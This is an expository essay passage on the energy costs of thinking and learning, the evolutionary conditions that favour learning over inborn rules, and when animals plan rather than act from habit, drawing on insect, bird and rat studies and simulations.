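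The 5% figure covers very different activities, including watching flickering lights, playing Tetris and listing words. It is an estimate for mental work in general and doesn't measure how much more energy planning takes than habit. That difference would have to be far larger than anything in these studies to matter much to a well-fed mammal.

Small increases in the brain's energy use may matter more to a hungry animal. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey argues that they add up for animals that evolved where food was scarce. Over 20 days of constant concentration, which nobody sustains, an extra 5% would add up to a full day's energy for the brain, but only a fifth of a day's energy for the resting body.

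### What learning adds

Learning seems to use more energy than most other mental activity. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that in experiments where people practised a new skill, energy use was usually highest at the start and could fall back to resting levels after training. They suggest that tasks are most demanding when they require the brain to change its structure.

Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*. They tracked glucose inside the neurons of mice, along with calcium, which indicates how active the neurons are. The neurons used significantly less glucose per task after the mice had learned it. This happened in several kinds of learning, and in some of them overall calcium activity did not change. The result resembles amortisation, but the mice had not necessarily switched from planning to habit, because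 the same kind of processing may have become more efficient.

None of this shows whether the ability to learn reduces an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. Biologists divide such disadvantages into constitutive costs, which an animal bears even if it never uses the ability, and induced costs, which arise when it learns, stores or recalls something. Constitutive costs are a kind of capacity cost, and induced costs are a kind of running cost.

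Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning over many generations and found that the flies' larvae competed less successfully than ordinary larvae when food was short. This is the best-known example of the ability to learn being a disadvantage even when it isn't used. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes the reverse experiment, in which flies whose ancestors had adapted to poor food learned less well. Since the effect appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be a chance feature of one set of flies.

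This does not prove that learning and growth compete for the same energy. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025), in *Nematode mind*, point out that one gene may affect both, or that selection may have favoured particular combinations of traits. In their own experiment, worms with a mutation in a single gene developed faster and died sooner under stressful light, and also seemed slightly worse at learning to avoid a smell. If learning and growth are linked this way in the flies, selection for learning could weaken the larvae even if a better brain used no extra energy.

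### Memories that flies make only when they can afford them

The evidence for an induced cost is stronger, because flies form different kinds of memory depending on how well fed they are. Adult fruit flies have long-term memory, which requires neurons to make new proteins, and another longer-lasting kind that does not. The second kind is called anaesthesia-resistant memory because it survives when the fly is chilled unconscious.

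Mery and Kawecki found that flies that had formed long-term memories were less able to survive without food and water. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat later found that flies stop forming long-term memories when food is short and form anaesthesia-resistant memories instead, as Eschment, Franz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases*. Forming this kind of memory uses less energy.

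Eschment and colleagues tested whether extra food has the opposite effect on larvae. A larva has less reason than an adult to form long-term memories, since its brain will be largely rebuilt when it turns into a fly. The researchers let some larvae feed on sugar for an hour, gave others only water, and then taught both groups to associate a smell with unpleasantly strong salt. Ten minutes later the two groups remembered equally well. But when the researchers chilled larvae for a minute after training, only the sugar-fed ones forgot. The sugar-fed larvae had formed a different kind of memory, which needed new proteins and lasted longer.

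The change depended on insulin, the hormone that signals the presence of sugar. Blocking insulin receptors in the part of the brain where larvae store memories of smells made sugar-fed larvae form the same chill-proof memory as the others. An hour of feeding on yeast, or a whole day on rich food, did not have the same effect as sugar. The larvae therefore seem to respond to a quick signal of available sugar rather than to their total energy reserves.

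Evidently, the mammalian cortex can also save some energy when food is short, but it becomes less accurate. Padamsey and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of mice and recorded from their visual cortex. According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, the neurons fired as many spikes as before but saved energy by controlling their resting voltage less strictly. As a result, they represented what the mice saw with less precision.

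### Wasps that learned better at no obvious cost

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, looked for constitutive costs in a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let female wasps feed on pupae on blue or yellow paper. A day later they released the wasps in a T-shaped maze with one colour at each end and counted how many went to the colour they had associated with food. They bred four groups only from females that learned quickly, and four others from females chosen at random. After 10 generations, selection had raised the learning score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 means a perfect one.

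The better learners had bodies and brains of the same size as the other wasps, no less fat, and no fewer eggs or offspring. They remembered at least as well over five days, so there was no sign that they had traded longer-lasting memory for stronger memory after one day.

These results do not rule out a moderate disadvantage for the better learners. They died at an estimated 22% higher rate, with a 95% interval from 12% lower to 69% higher. Liefting and colleagues gave the wasps in the lifespan test honey and water throughout their lives. Mery and Kawecki's flies showed their disadvantage when food was short, so a test with plentiful food could easily miss a similar disadvantage in wasps.

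The wasp team did find one hint that being a good learner has a downside. After generation 10, it stopped selecting some of the better learners and selected others once every six or seven generations. By generation 32, the wasps under occasional selection scored 25 points above the unselected ones, while those no longer under selection scored about 17 points above them. Liefting and colleagues interpret this as a slow return to ordinary learning, which suggests that good learners are at a small disadvantage. But scores varied so much between generations that the team could not compare generation 32 with generation 10. The wasps no longer under selection may not have declined at all, if those under occasional selection kept improving.

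The insect experiments show that better learning can have a substantial drawback, but not that it always does. Insects may also be a poor guide to mammals. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka suggest that mental activity may take up a larger share of an insect's energy than of a mammal's. They also suggest that reptiles might save energy by lying still, because they can then cool down, which slows their neurons. Nobody seems to have tested either idea directly.

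### Why thinking feels hard

Concentrating feels like hard work, even though it uses so little energy. For some years, many psychologists thought that self-control used up the brain's glucose, partly because a sugary drink seemed to restore people's performance in experiments. Other researchers could not replicate this effect. Blood glucose also fell after mental work by much less than the amount that was supposed to restore performance.

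Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2013, one of several that Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka consider consistent with the energy measurements. On their account, the feeling of effort reflects an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same mental abilities. Some abilities, such as holding several things in mind at once, can serve only a few purposes at a time. Someone who uses them to add up a column of figures can't also use them to plan a journey or follow a conversation. The feeling of effort prompts people to switch when something else would be more worthwhile.

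This explains why felt effort and energy use are so poorly matched. Seeing occupies a large part of the cortex but feels effortless because the visual system has few other uses. Mental arithmetic feels tiring because it occupies abilities that many other tasks need. The account also implies that the same sums should feel harder when there is something better to do, although they take no more energy.

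The first explanation less easily accounts for the exhaustion that people feel at the end of a demanding day, even when they have nothing better to do. A second explanation may account for it better. Researchers found in 2022 that long periods of demanding mental work made glutamate build up in the prefrontal cortex, a region important for self-control, but not in the visual cortex. Too much glutamate is toxic, so fatigue may result from the difficulty of keeping it at a safe level. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, prefer an explanation based on how the brain allocates energy rather than how much it uses in total.

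Opportunity cost and energy may be more closely linked than this debate suggests. If Lennie is right, the cortex has enough energy for only a small fraction of its neurons to signal strongly at once. Using some neurons for one task leaves less energy for other tasks, even though the brain's total consumption barely changes. The energy limit would then mainly restrict how many things an animal can think about at the same time.

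### The price of having a brain and the price of using it

The 65 kg man in Aiello's table has a brain that uses 14.6 watts, or about 300 kilocalories a day, even at rest. If eight hours of concentration raises his brain's energy use by 5%, he needs only about 5 kilocalories more. For a mammal, then, capacity cost is far higher than the energy part of running cost. Natural selection can therefore save a mammal much more energy by changing the size or efficiency of its brain than by making it think less often.

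Learning is the main exception. Forming a lasting memory requires making new proteins and changing synapses, and a fly that is short of food fares better if it doesn't form one. The process can have a large effect on how well the animal does, even though the memory itself is tiny.

These figures also weaken a common explanation of habits, that they save energy. An animal may use less energy on a task it has learned well, but the energy a mammal could save by not planning is probably too small to explain why it so often acts from habit. It is more likely that a mammal stops planning once a habit works because planning takes time and uses neurons that have other uses.

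## When a changing world favours learning over fixed rules

Flies that learn well compete poorly when food is short, so learning should spread only where its benefits outweigh such drawbacks. The psychologist Timothy Johnston argued in 1982 that the main benefit of learning is that it lets animals adapt to things that change within their lifetimes. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens tried to quantify this idea and found it incomplete.

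### Change between lives and change within them

Stephens (1990) describes in *Foraging Theory* an imaginary animal that can feed in two places. One is always mediocre, while the other is sometimes good and sometimes bad but always looks the same, so the animal can learn its current state only by feeding there. The animal can use its experience, leaving after a bad result and returning occasionally to check, or it can ignore experience and always feed in the place that is better on average. Stephens asked how this choice depends on *persistence*, the probability that the changing place stays in the same state from one period to the next.

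Suppose a good meal is worth 2, a bad one 0 and a mediocre one 1. Persistence is the chance that a place stays good or bad from one meal to the next. If persistence is 50%, the next meal in the same place after a good one is worth 1 on average, no more than the mediocre food. Experience is then useless, even though the world changes constantly. If persistence is 90%, the next meal after a good one is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and an animal that remembers its last meal does much better. The value of learning kept rising with persistence, whereas Stephens had expected it to peak at some intermediate level of variability.

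The effect of change therefore depends on when it happens. Change between generations favours learning when it makes inborn rules unreliable, but change within an animal's lifetime favours a fixed rule when it makes past experience a poor guide to the future. Stephens developed this distinction in 1991. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within a generation.

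Other biologists do predict a peak in the middle. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, of consistent behavioural differences, expect flexible behaviour where the environment varies moderately, and fixed behaviour where it hardly varies or varies too much. Both views can be right, because speeding up a single process of change weakens both kinds of predictability. Suppose one of two foods is better, a generation lasts 100 days, and the foods swap places with a fixed probability p each day. The chance that the same food is better k days later is (1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2:

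| Chance of a swap each day | Same food better tomorrow | Same food better a generation later | What works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | An inborn preference |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 57% | Learning |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 50% | Any fixed choice |

When the foods swap very rarely, an inborn preference and learning both work, but the preference avoids the drawbacks of learning. When they swap about once in 100 days, an inborn preference is little better than a guess, while yesterday's meal is an excellent guide to today's.

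### Flies that evolved to learn, or not to

Researchers bred the guppies and wasps described earlier by choosing which animals would reproduce. This method can show what else changes along with a trait, but not which conditions in nature would favour it. Experimenters can instead design an environment and let a population evolve in it, as Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) explain in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*. To test whether large seeds select for large beaks, for example, an experimenter would give some birds large seeds and others small ones for many generations, rather than breeding the birds with the biggest beaks.

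In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) used this method to test the theory on fruit flies. They varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how consistently the same action was best (its "fixity"). According to Burns and Saltz (2024) in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, the experimenters added bitter quinine to one kind of food and let the flies explore at their own pace.

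Learning should evolve when the reliability of experience exceeds the fixity of the best action by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning. Suppose experience correctly identifies the better food 80% of the time. If the same food is better in 60% of generations, a fly that follows experience is right 80% of the time and a fly with the best inborn preference only 60%. If the same food is better in 95% of generations, the fly with the inborn preference does better, although experience is just as reliable as before.

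The flies evolved as this reasoning predicts. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that over 30 generations the combination of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. Some environments selected against learning, which is important because a prediction of more learning everywhere would be much easier to meet.

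In a second experiment, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied whether smells or colours were reliable. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable in their environment than about the other, so selection had changed what they learned easily and not only how well they learned in general.

A comparison of two wild species shows how hard it is to apply the theory outside the laboratory. *Drosophila simulans* lives on many kinds of fruit in much of the world. Its close relative *Drosophila sechellia* lives only in the Seychelles and eats almost nothing but noni, a fruit toxic to other flies. Burns and Saltz found no evidence that the generalist learned in any of their tests, although one might expect it to be the better learner. The specialist learned to avoid a taste paired with quinine but, oddly, to approach a visual pattern paired with quinine.

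This doesn't mean that *D. simulans* can't learn, since other researchers have found that both species learn to avoid smells that accompany electric shocks. It also isn't strong evidence against Stephens. A species can occupy many habitats while each fly spends its life in one of them, so the number of habitats is a poor measure of how well a fly's experience predicts its future.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) acknowledge in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that direct tests remain few, and add that the definition of "change" differs between models, which makes results hard to compare. The experiments are also slow. Burnham and colleagues calculate that 50 generations of an animal that lives for two weeks take two years. Dunlap's laboratory had kept some of its evolved flies to study the costs of learning, but lost them when it closed during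 the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*.

### How long a life makes learning worthwhile

Even reliable experience is useless to an animal that dies before it can act on it. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, examined the effect of lifetime with a *two-armed bandit*, a simple gambling problem. An agent has two levers, or "arms", and can pull one of them at each of T steps, where T is its lifetime. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward μ, which stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives. It comes from a bell curve:

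μ ~ N(−1, σₚ²)

The uncertain arm is therefore worse than the safe one on average, but better in some lives. The spread σₚ measures how much the world differs between lives. Individual rewards also vary around μ, with a spread of σₗ, so the agent may need many pulls to estimate μ. Lange and Sprekeler use σₗ to represent how hard the task is to learn.

The agent's best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then stay with whichever arm seems better. The best number of trial pulls, n*, is the value of n that maximises the expected total reward:

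−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the expected loss from the trial pulls, each of which gives −1 on average. E is an average over possible lives, and μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the trials. This estimate combines the rewards the agent saw with its prior expectation of −1. The agent keeps pulling the uncertain arm for the remaining T − n steps only if μ̂ is above 0.

Without noise (σₗ = 0), one pull reveals μ exactly. The agent then earns μ at every later step if μ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The average gain per later step is

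σₚ × φ(1/σₚ) − Φ(−1/σₚ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. For σₚ = 1 this is 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833. The trial pull loses 1 on average, so the agent needs about 1 / 0.0833 = 12 later steps to break even, or a lifetime of about 13. The same calculation for other spreads gives:

| Spread between lives (σₚ) | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Gain per later step | Later steps needed |
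|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 3 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 236 |

Halving the spread σₚ from 1 to 0.5 makes the lifetime needed to justify exploring almost 20 times as long, because the uncertain arm is better in a seventh as many lives and its average advantage when it is better is about a third as large. An agent that lives for 100 steps should therefore explore when σₚ is 1 but never pull the uncertain arm when σₚ is 0.5, even though a single pull would reveal that arm's payoff.

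Noise has the same effect as a narrower spread between lives. After n noisy pulls, the formula for the gain still holds if s replaces σₚ, where

s² = σₚ² × nσₚ² / (nσₚ² + σₗ²)

With σₚ and σₗ both equal to 1, a single pull gains only 0.025 per later step, so the agent needs about 40 later steps to recover its loss. Lange and Sprekeler's appendix gives a larger variance for the estimate μ̂ than the one used here, because it gives the uncertainty about μ that remains after the pulls instead of how much the estimate varies for a given μ. If their calculations used the larger variance, they somewhat understated the value of learning. Without noise both variances are zero, so the examples in the table are unaffected.

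An agent may thus do best with a fixed choice either because its world varies so little that the same choice is nearly always right, or because its world varies a lot but takes too long to learn about. Inborn behaviour can be a sign of either kind of world.

### Why the border is sharp

One might expect the best amount of exploration to shrink gradually to zero as learning gets harder, but it drops suddenly. The formula shows why when the lifetime is 100, σₚ is 1 and σₗ is 1.5:

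| Trial pulls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | 0 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

Three pulls are best, but one is worse than none because a single noisy reward rarely changes the agent's decision. If σₗ rises only to 1.6, any number of pulls gives a negative total, so the best number is zero.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks on the same problem. At each step, a network received its last action, its last reward and the time. The researchers adjusted its parameters across 30,000 lives but kept them fixed within each life, so the network could learn during a life only by carrying information forward in its internal activity. Training across lives corresponds roughly to evolution, and the changes in activity within a life correspond roughly to an animal's learning.

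The researchers measured exploration by testing the networks on bandits whose uncertain arm was always worse and counting how often the networks pulled it. The trained networks explored or made a fixed choice in roughly the conditions the theory predicts, and longer lifetimes made exploration more common. Networks that had settled on a fixed choice pulled the safe arm even in lifetimes where the uncertain arm was better.

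The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points on a version of the task near the border, where exploring was slightly better than not exploring. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, and the others explored and learned. Farther from the border, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

The two peaks in expected reward plausibly explain this. A network that has stopped exploring would do worse if it made one trial pull, so small adjustments tend to leave it where it is, even though two or three pulls would do better than none. Training can therefore produce a fixed rule where learning would be better, and a single trained network may not be typical of what the same procedure produces. Lange and Sprekeler also warn against averaging over many trained networks, since the average may describe none of them.

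### Do large brains protect animals from change?

The *cognitive buffer hypothesis* holds that large brains evolved because they help animals survive when conditions change. A raven that can find new kinds of food, for example, may get through a winter that kills less flexible birds. Trevor Fristoe recalls in *Revealing the colonizing brain* that his colleague Carlos Botero saw a way to test this. If large brains act as a buffer, populations of large-brained species should stay steady even when conditions vary greatly.

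*Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) tested this in 126 species of North American land birds, using an annual survey of breeding birds that began in 1966. Species with larger brains for their body size had steadier populations, and environmental variation affected their numbers less. Earlier work by Daniel Sol and others, cited by Niemelä and colleagues, also supports this. It found that large-brained birds survived better than small-brained ones in places new to them.

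There is less support for the hypothesis's historical claim that larger brains evolved in response to variable habitats. Fristoe and colleagues reconstructed when birds evolved larger brains and when they moved into variable habitats, and found that the larger brains often came first. *Which came first*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones. They seem to have evolved for other reasons and then made it easier for birds to move into seasonal, unpredictable places.

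Some birds survive harsh winters without large brains. WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019) describes later work by Fristoe and Botero on species that eat fibrous food, which is available even in winter but requires a large gut to digest. These birds also have many offspring each year, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad season. Large-brained birds tend to raise fewer young and spend more time on each, so their numbers can't easily recover as quickly. The trade-off between a large gut and a large brain also fits the expensive-brain hypothesis.

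Stephens's distinction helps to explain why the evidence on variable habitats is so mixed. Because winter comes every year, an inborn rule such as putting on fat when the days get shorter can work equally well for every generation of birds. Seasons can therefore change a habitat enormously without making inborn rules less reliable. The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers separated regular seasons from changes that neither evolution nor early experience could have prepared a bird for.

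### Simulated seasons

*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) tested the hypothesis in a simulation. Agents moved around a 20 × 20 grid, eating edible items and avoiding poisonous ones, which they could tell apart by colour. Each life lasted 100 steps and contained one to four seasons, each with its own edible and poisonous colours.

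A small neural network controlled each agent. Every generation had 150 agents, and each practised for 1,000 rounds before the researchers scored it. The best 15 then produced offspring, which inherited the design and starting parameters of the parents' networks, with mutations, but nothing the parents had learned. Each run lasted 400 generations, and the researchers did 20 runs for each number of seasons.

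In half of the experiments, network size had no effect on energy use. Networks grew, but the number of seasons made no significant difference to their final size. In the other half, energy use rose in proportion to the number of connections and processing units. A network of the starting size used one edible item's worth of energy over its life, and a network twice that size used two. In these experiments, networks tended to be smaller when there were more seasons (a rank correlation of −0.43), and those that evolved with four seasons were significantly smaller than those that evolved with one or two.

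Heesom-Green and colleagues interpret this as evidence for the expensive-brain hypothesis and against the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Agents ate less when there were more seasons, so on this view they had too little energy to support large networks. They point to studies of frogs, marsupials and other mammals that link stronger seasons to smaller brains. But one study they cite, of Old World monkeys and apes, reports that large brains buffer the effects of seasonal habitats on energy supply.

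The simulation lacks the energy budget that this interpretation requires. An agent that ate little did not starve or die sooner. Its score was the food it ate minus an energy charge for the size of its network, so extra connections raised the score whenever they brought in more food than their charge, however little the agent ate in total. With more seasons, smaller networks probably evolved because extra connections brought in less additional food. In every environment, agents ate about equally well with and without the charge, so much of the additional size of the networks that evolved without it seems to have been of little use.

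A more serious problem is that the simulated world hardly changed in the way that matters for learning. The researchers assigned eight colours at the start of each run, four edible and four poisonous, and kept the assignment for all 400 generations. A fixed rule to eat the edible colours and avoid the poisonous ones would therefore have worked in every season of every life. The networks had no memory from one step to the next, so they could not have kept track of the season anyway.

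More seasons made the task harder, because an agent had to distinguish eight colours instead of two and had a quarter as much practice with each pair. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how large a network evolves when connections use energy and the task gets harder, but much weaker evidence about whether change favours flexible behaviour. A better test would swap the meanings of the colours between lives, or at unpredictable times within a life, and give the networks a memory.

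### Learning without looking ahead

An animal can learn from experience without planning. In the two-armed bandit, for example, an agent can follow the best strategy without imagining any future steps. It tries the uncertain arm a set number of times, averages the rewards and stays with that arm if the average is above zero. Calculating the best number of trials requires considering the future, but evolution or training can set that number in advance, which is a form of amortisation.

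A system can also search without learning. Stockfish, the chess engine that supplied the training data for Ruoss and colleagues' network, searches through many possible continuations before each move but learns nothing from the games it plays. A system can therefore do either one alone, both or neither.

Bergman and Feldman describe a kind of learning that is closer to planning. The individual builds a representation of its environment and uses it to predict what will happen next, but does not necessarily use it to compare possible actions.

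Lange and Sprekeler's second task shows that such learning can be hard to tell from planning. Their networks moved around a small maze that contained three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the medium and large ones changed places between lives and were harder to find. Each time a network reached a reward, it returned to the start and could go again. Networks trained for short lives repeatedly went to the small reward. Those trained for longer lives first looked for the medium reward, and those trained for still longer lives looked for the large one.

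Once a network had found the large reward, it took a shorter route back to it. When too little time remained to reach the large reward, it went to the small one instead. Lange and Sprekeler regard this as a clear sign that the networks used a model of the maze. They may be right, but the networks also received the time as an input, so a learned rule to head for the small reward after a certain step could produce the same switch.

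The flies in these experiments had even less need to plan. When choosing between two foods, a fly that updates a stored preference can do as well as one that imagines the result of each choice. A world that changes between generations can therefore select for better learning without selecting for planning.

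## When looking ahead beats habit

A stored preference is a poor guide when the value of an outcome has changed but the animal has not yet had a chance to act on the change. Psychologists' standard test for habits creates this situation by making a food unappealing after an animal has learned to work for it. Experimenters have used it to find out when rats plan and when they act from habit.

### How rats turn plans into habits

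*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) brought together the results of many such experiments. Usually, a rat has to press a lever and then put its nose into a food tray. After moderate training, rats take account of the change in the food, but after long training, pressing usually becomes a habit.

There are two exceptions. A rat that can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another still takes account of a change in either food after long training. Rats also seem to keep predicting the result of entering the tray, the last action in the sequence. The evidence for this is weaker because the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of animals.

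Experiments on rats with brain damage suggest that planning and habit depend on separate systems, each of which can take over when the other fails. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keep planning no matter how long they train, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act from habit even after only moderate training.

Daw and colleagues explain the division between planning and habit by accuracy. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about an outcome immediately changes the estimate of every action that leads to it. But the brain can't follow every possible future, so errors build up with each step of the search. A habit needs no search, but its stored value changes slowly, because the effect of a reward spreads back through the sequence of actions one step at a time.

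In their model, each action's value comes from whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. Planning starts out more accurate, but with training the habit system becomes more accurate for the lever. It doesn't for the tray, which takes one fewer step to evaluate. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, so planning also stays more accurate.

This account explains habits without appealing to the energy or time that search uses. However, it depends on an assumption about how much error each step of search adds. Without that error, the simulated planner would have remained more certain than the habit system.

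### What another second of thought is worth

Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look one way and then the other before they choose. They do this much less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, therefore built a model around time. Their planner finds the exact value of an action but needs τ seconds to do so. Their habit system answers at once, with an estimate and a measure of how uncertain it is. The animal should plan only if the value of computation is positive:

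value of computation = expected improvement − R̄ × τ

R̄ is the average reward the animal has been getting per second, so R̄ × τ is the reward it gives up by standing still for time τ. The expected improvement from looking ahead depends on whether the result could change the animal's choice. Finding out that the option it already thinks is best is better than expected has no value, because the animal would have chosen it anyway.

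Suppose a rat's habit system values the left arm of a maze at 10 pellets and the right arm at 8. Working out the true value of the right arm takes 2 seconds, and the rat has been earning 0.4 pellets a second, so planning costs 0.8 pellets. At fork A, the right arm holds either 4 or 12 pellets, with equal probability. If the rat works out that it holds 12, it switches and gains 2. If it holds 4, the rat goes left as before. The value of computation is

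½ × 2 + ½ × 0 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

At fork B, the right arm holds either 7 or 9 pellets. The average is still 8, but the left arm is better in both cases, so planning can't improve the choice.

| Situation | Expected improvement | Cost of 2 seconds | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork A | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Fork B | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Fork A, when the rat has been earning twice as much | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

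The rat should plan at fork A but not at fork B, even though the two forks look the same on average and planning takes equally long at both. If food has been coming in twice as fast, the rat should not plan at fork A either.

When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement has the same formula as the gain from exploring in Lange and Sprekeler's two-armed bandit. An animal can estimate this improvement quickly from the uncertainty of its habits, without planning first.

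Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with this rule. The simulated rat stopped deliberating after about 100 rewards. When the food lost its value after 40 rewards, the rat's preference for the lever disappeared at once, but when it lost its value after 240, the rat kept pressing. The model also predicts that the overtrained rat will start planning again after a delay. Experimenters deliver no food during the test, so the average reward falls towards zero and the rat gives up little by taking time to deliberate.

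The model is consistent with the finding that rats with two levers and two equally good foods keep planning. The habit system's estimates don't show which lever is better, and they stay uncertain because old experience fades. The model predicts that a habit would form if one food were clearly better. In Daw and colleagues' model, the relative value of the foods makes no difference, so an experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

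The time-based model fits people less closely. It correctly predicts that they respond more slowly while working out a new rule than while applying it. But it also predicts that response time rises in proportion to the number of options, whereas unpractised people's response times rise with the logarithm of that number.

*Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) proposes that habit and planning collaborate rather than simply compete for control. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), people who had learned a habitual sequence had only 600 milliseconds for each response. At least half of them still seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it suited their goal. Time pressure may therefore change the mixture of habit and planning more often than it stops one of them from working.

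### Prey among obstacles

Pressing a lever leads to much the same result every time, but in a chase the result of each move depends on what the other animal does next. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal trying to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away on a 15 × 15 grid. The predator started in a random place, headed for the prey about three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. On average, it was one and a half times as fast as the prey.

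Some prey planned before every move using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The researchers let the prey simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states. Even 5,000 states cover only about six moves, since four directions at each move give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Other prey acted from habit. They picked a complete route that had worked before, favouring routes with the best record, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

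The researchers first used an empty grid to represent open water and let the prey see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw farther survived more often, and they also gained more from simulating more states. But habit did about as well as the most extensive planning at every visual range. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edge of the grid, so a remembered route was good enough.

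To represent land, the researchers added obstacles and let the prey see in all directions until an obstacle blocked the view. They generated 20 layouts at each of 10 levels of clutter, which they measured by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of squares that contain an obstacle. Converting the entropy values back into shares shows how little clutter was needed:

| Entropy | Squares with obstacles | Survival |
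|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 5% | No significant difference between planning and habit |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 to 15% | Planning clearly better |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 19 to 32% | No significant difference between planning and habit |

The route along the edge still worked when there were few obstacles, and the prey had few routes to choose from when there were many. In between, several routes could succeed, and the best one depended on what the predator did. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and drew the predator to one side before escaping on the other.

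Planning prey needed good eyesight to gain this advantage. When they could see no more than five squares in layouts of this kind, they often lost track of the predator and survived no more often than habitual prey that could see far.

The researchers also tested prey that followed a habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing areas where many paths met. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned before every move.

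Mugan and MacIver connect these results to vertebrates' move onto land about 380 million years ago. Air is much clearer than water, so visual range increased about a hundredfold. An animal that once had about a second to respond to what it saw could now have at least a hundred times as long. They also compared their layouts with measurements of natural habitats. Open water and dense reefs resembled the layouts where habit was enough, while savanna-like mixtures of open ground and cover resembled those where planning worked better. The researchers suggest that life on land therefore favoured brains that could plan during a chase.

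Living animals fit this idea only partly. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles' brains may be too small or too slow. Among invertebrates, the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and from cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp eyesight, although cephalopods live in water. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began earlier, in mammals that navigated by smell among things that stayed in place.

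### What the simulated prey had for free

The simulated prey knew the whole map and had an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal has to learn both, and errors in what it learned would matter more the farther ahead it looked. The simulations therefore show how useful planning is when predictions are good, but not how accurate predictions must be for planning to help.

The habitual prey followed routes taken from successful escapes by prey that planned with 5,000 states. This was meant to give both kinds of prey the same knowledge, but it made the habits unusually rigid. A prey animal following a route would walk straight into a predator that stepped in front of it. A habit in Daw and colleagues' sense attaches a value to each action in each situation, including where the predator is, so prey with that kind of habit could dodge without looking ahead. Some of the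 advantage of planning may therefore have come from responding to the predator rather than from looking ahead, and the simulations can't show how much.

The predator also waited while the prey planned, so simulating 5,000 states took no more time in the chase than simulating one. The experiment therefore did not test the plausible idea that animals on land had more time to think.

### Learning when to pause

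In Jensen and colleagues' maze task, an artificial network could simulate a route before it moved, but doing so took time. The researchers gave the same task to 94 people online and paid them a small bonus for each trip to the goal. They estimated each person's thinking time by measuring how quickly that person responded when the screen showed the best route, then allowing for this delay in the other mazes. Like the network, people thought longest before the first step of a trip and when they were far from the goal.

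The network matched people much less closely on individual moves. The researchers made it repeat each person's moves and recorded how likely it was to simulate a route at each point. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.19 with the person's thinking time, compared with 0.27 for distance to the goal. When the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation fell to 0.07, which accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variation. The network helps explain why people pause more in some kinds of situation, but it predicts individual pauses poorly.

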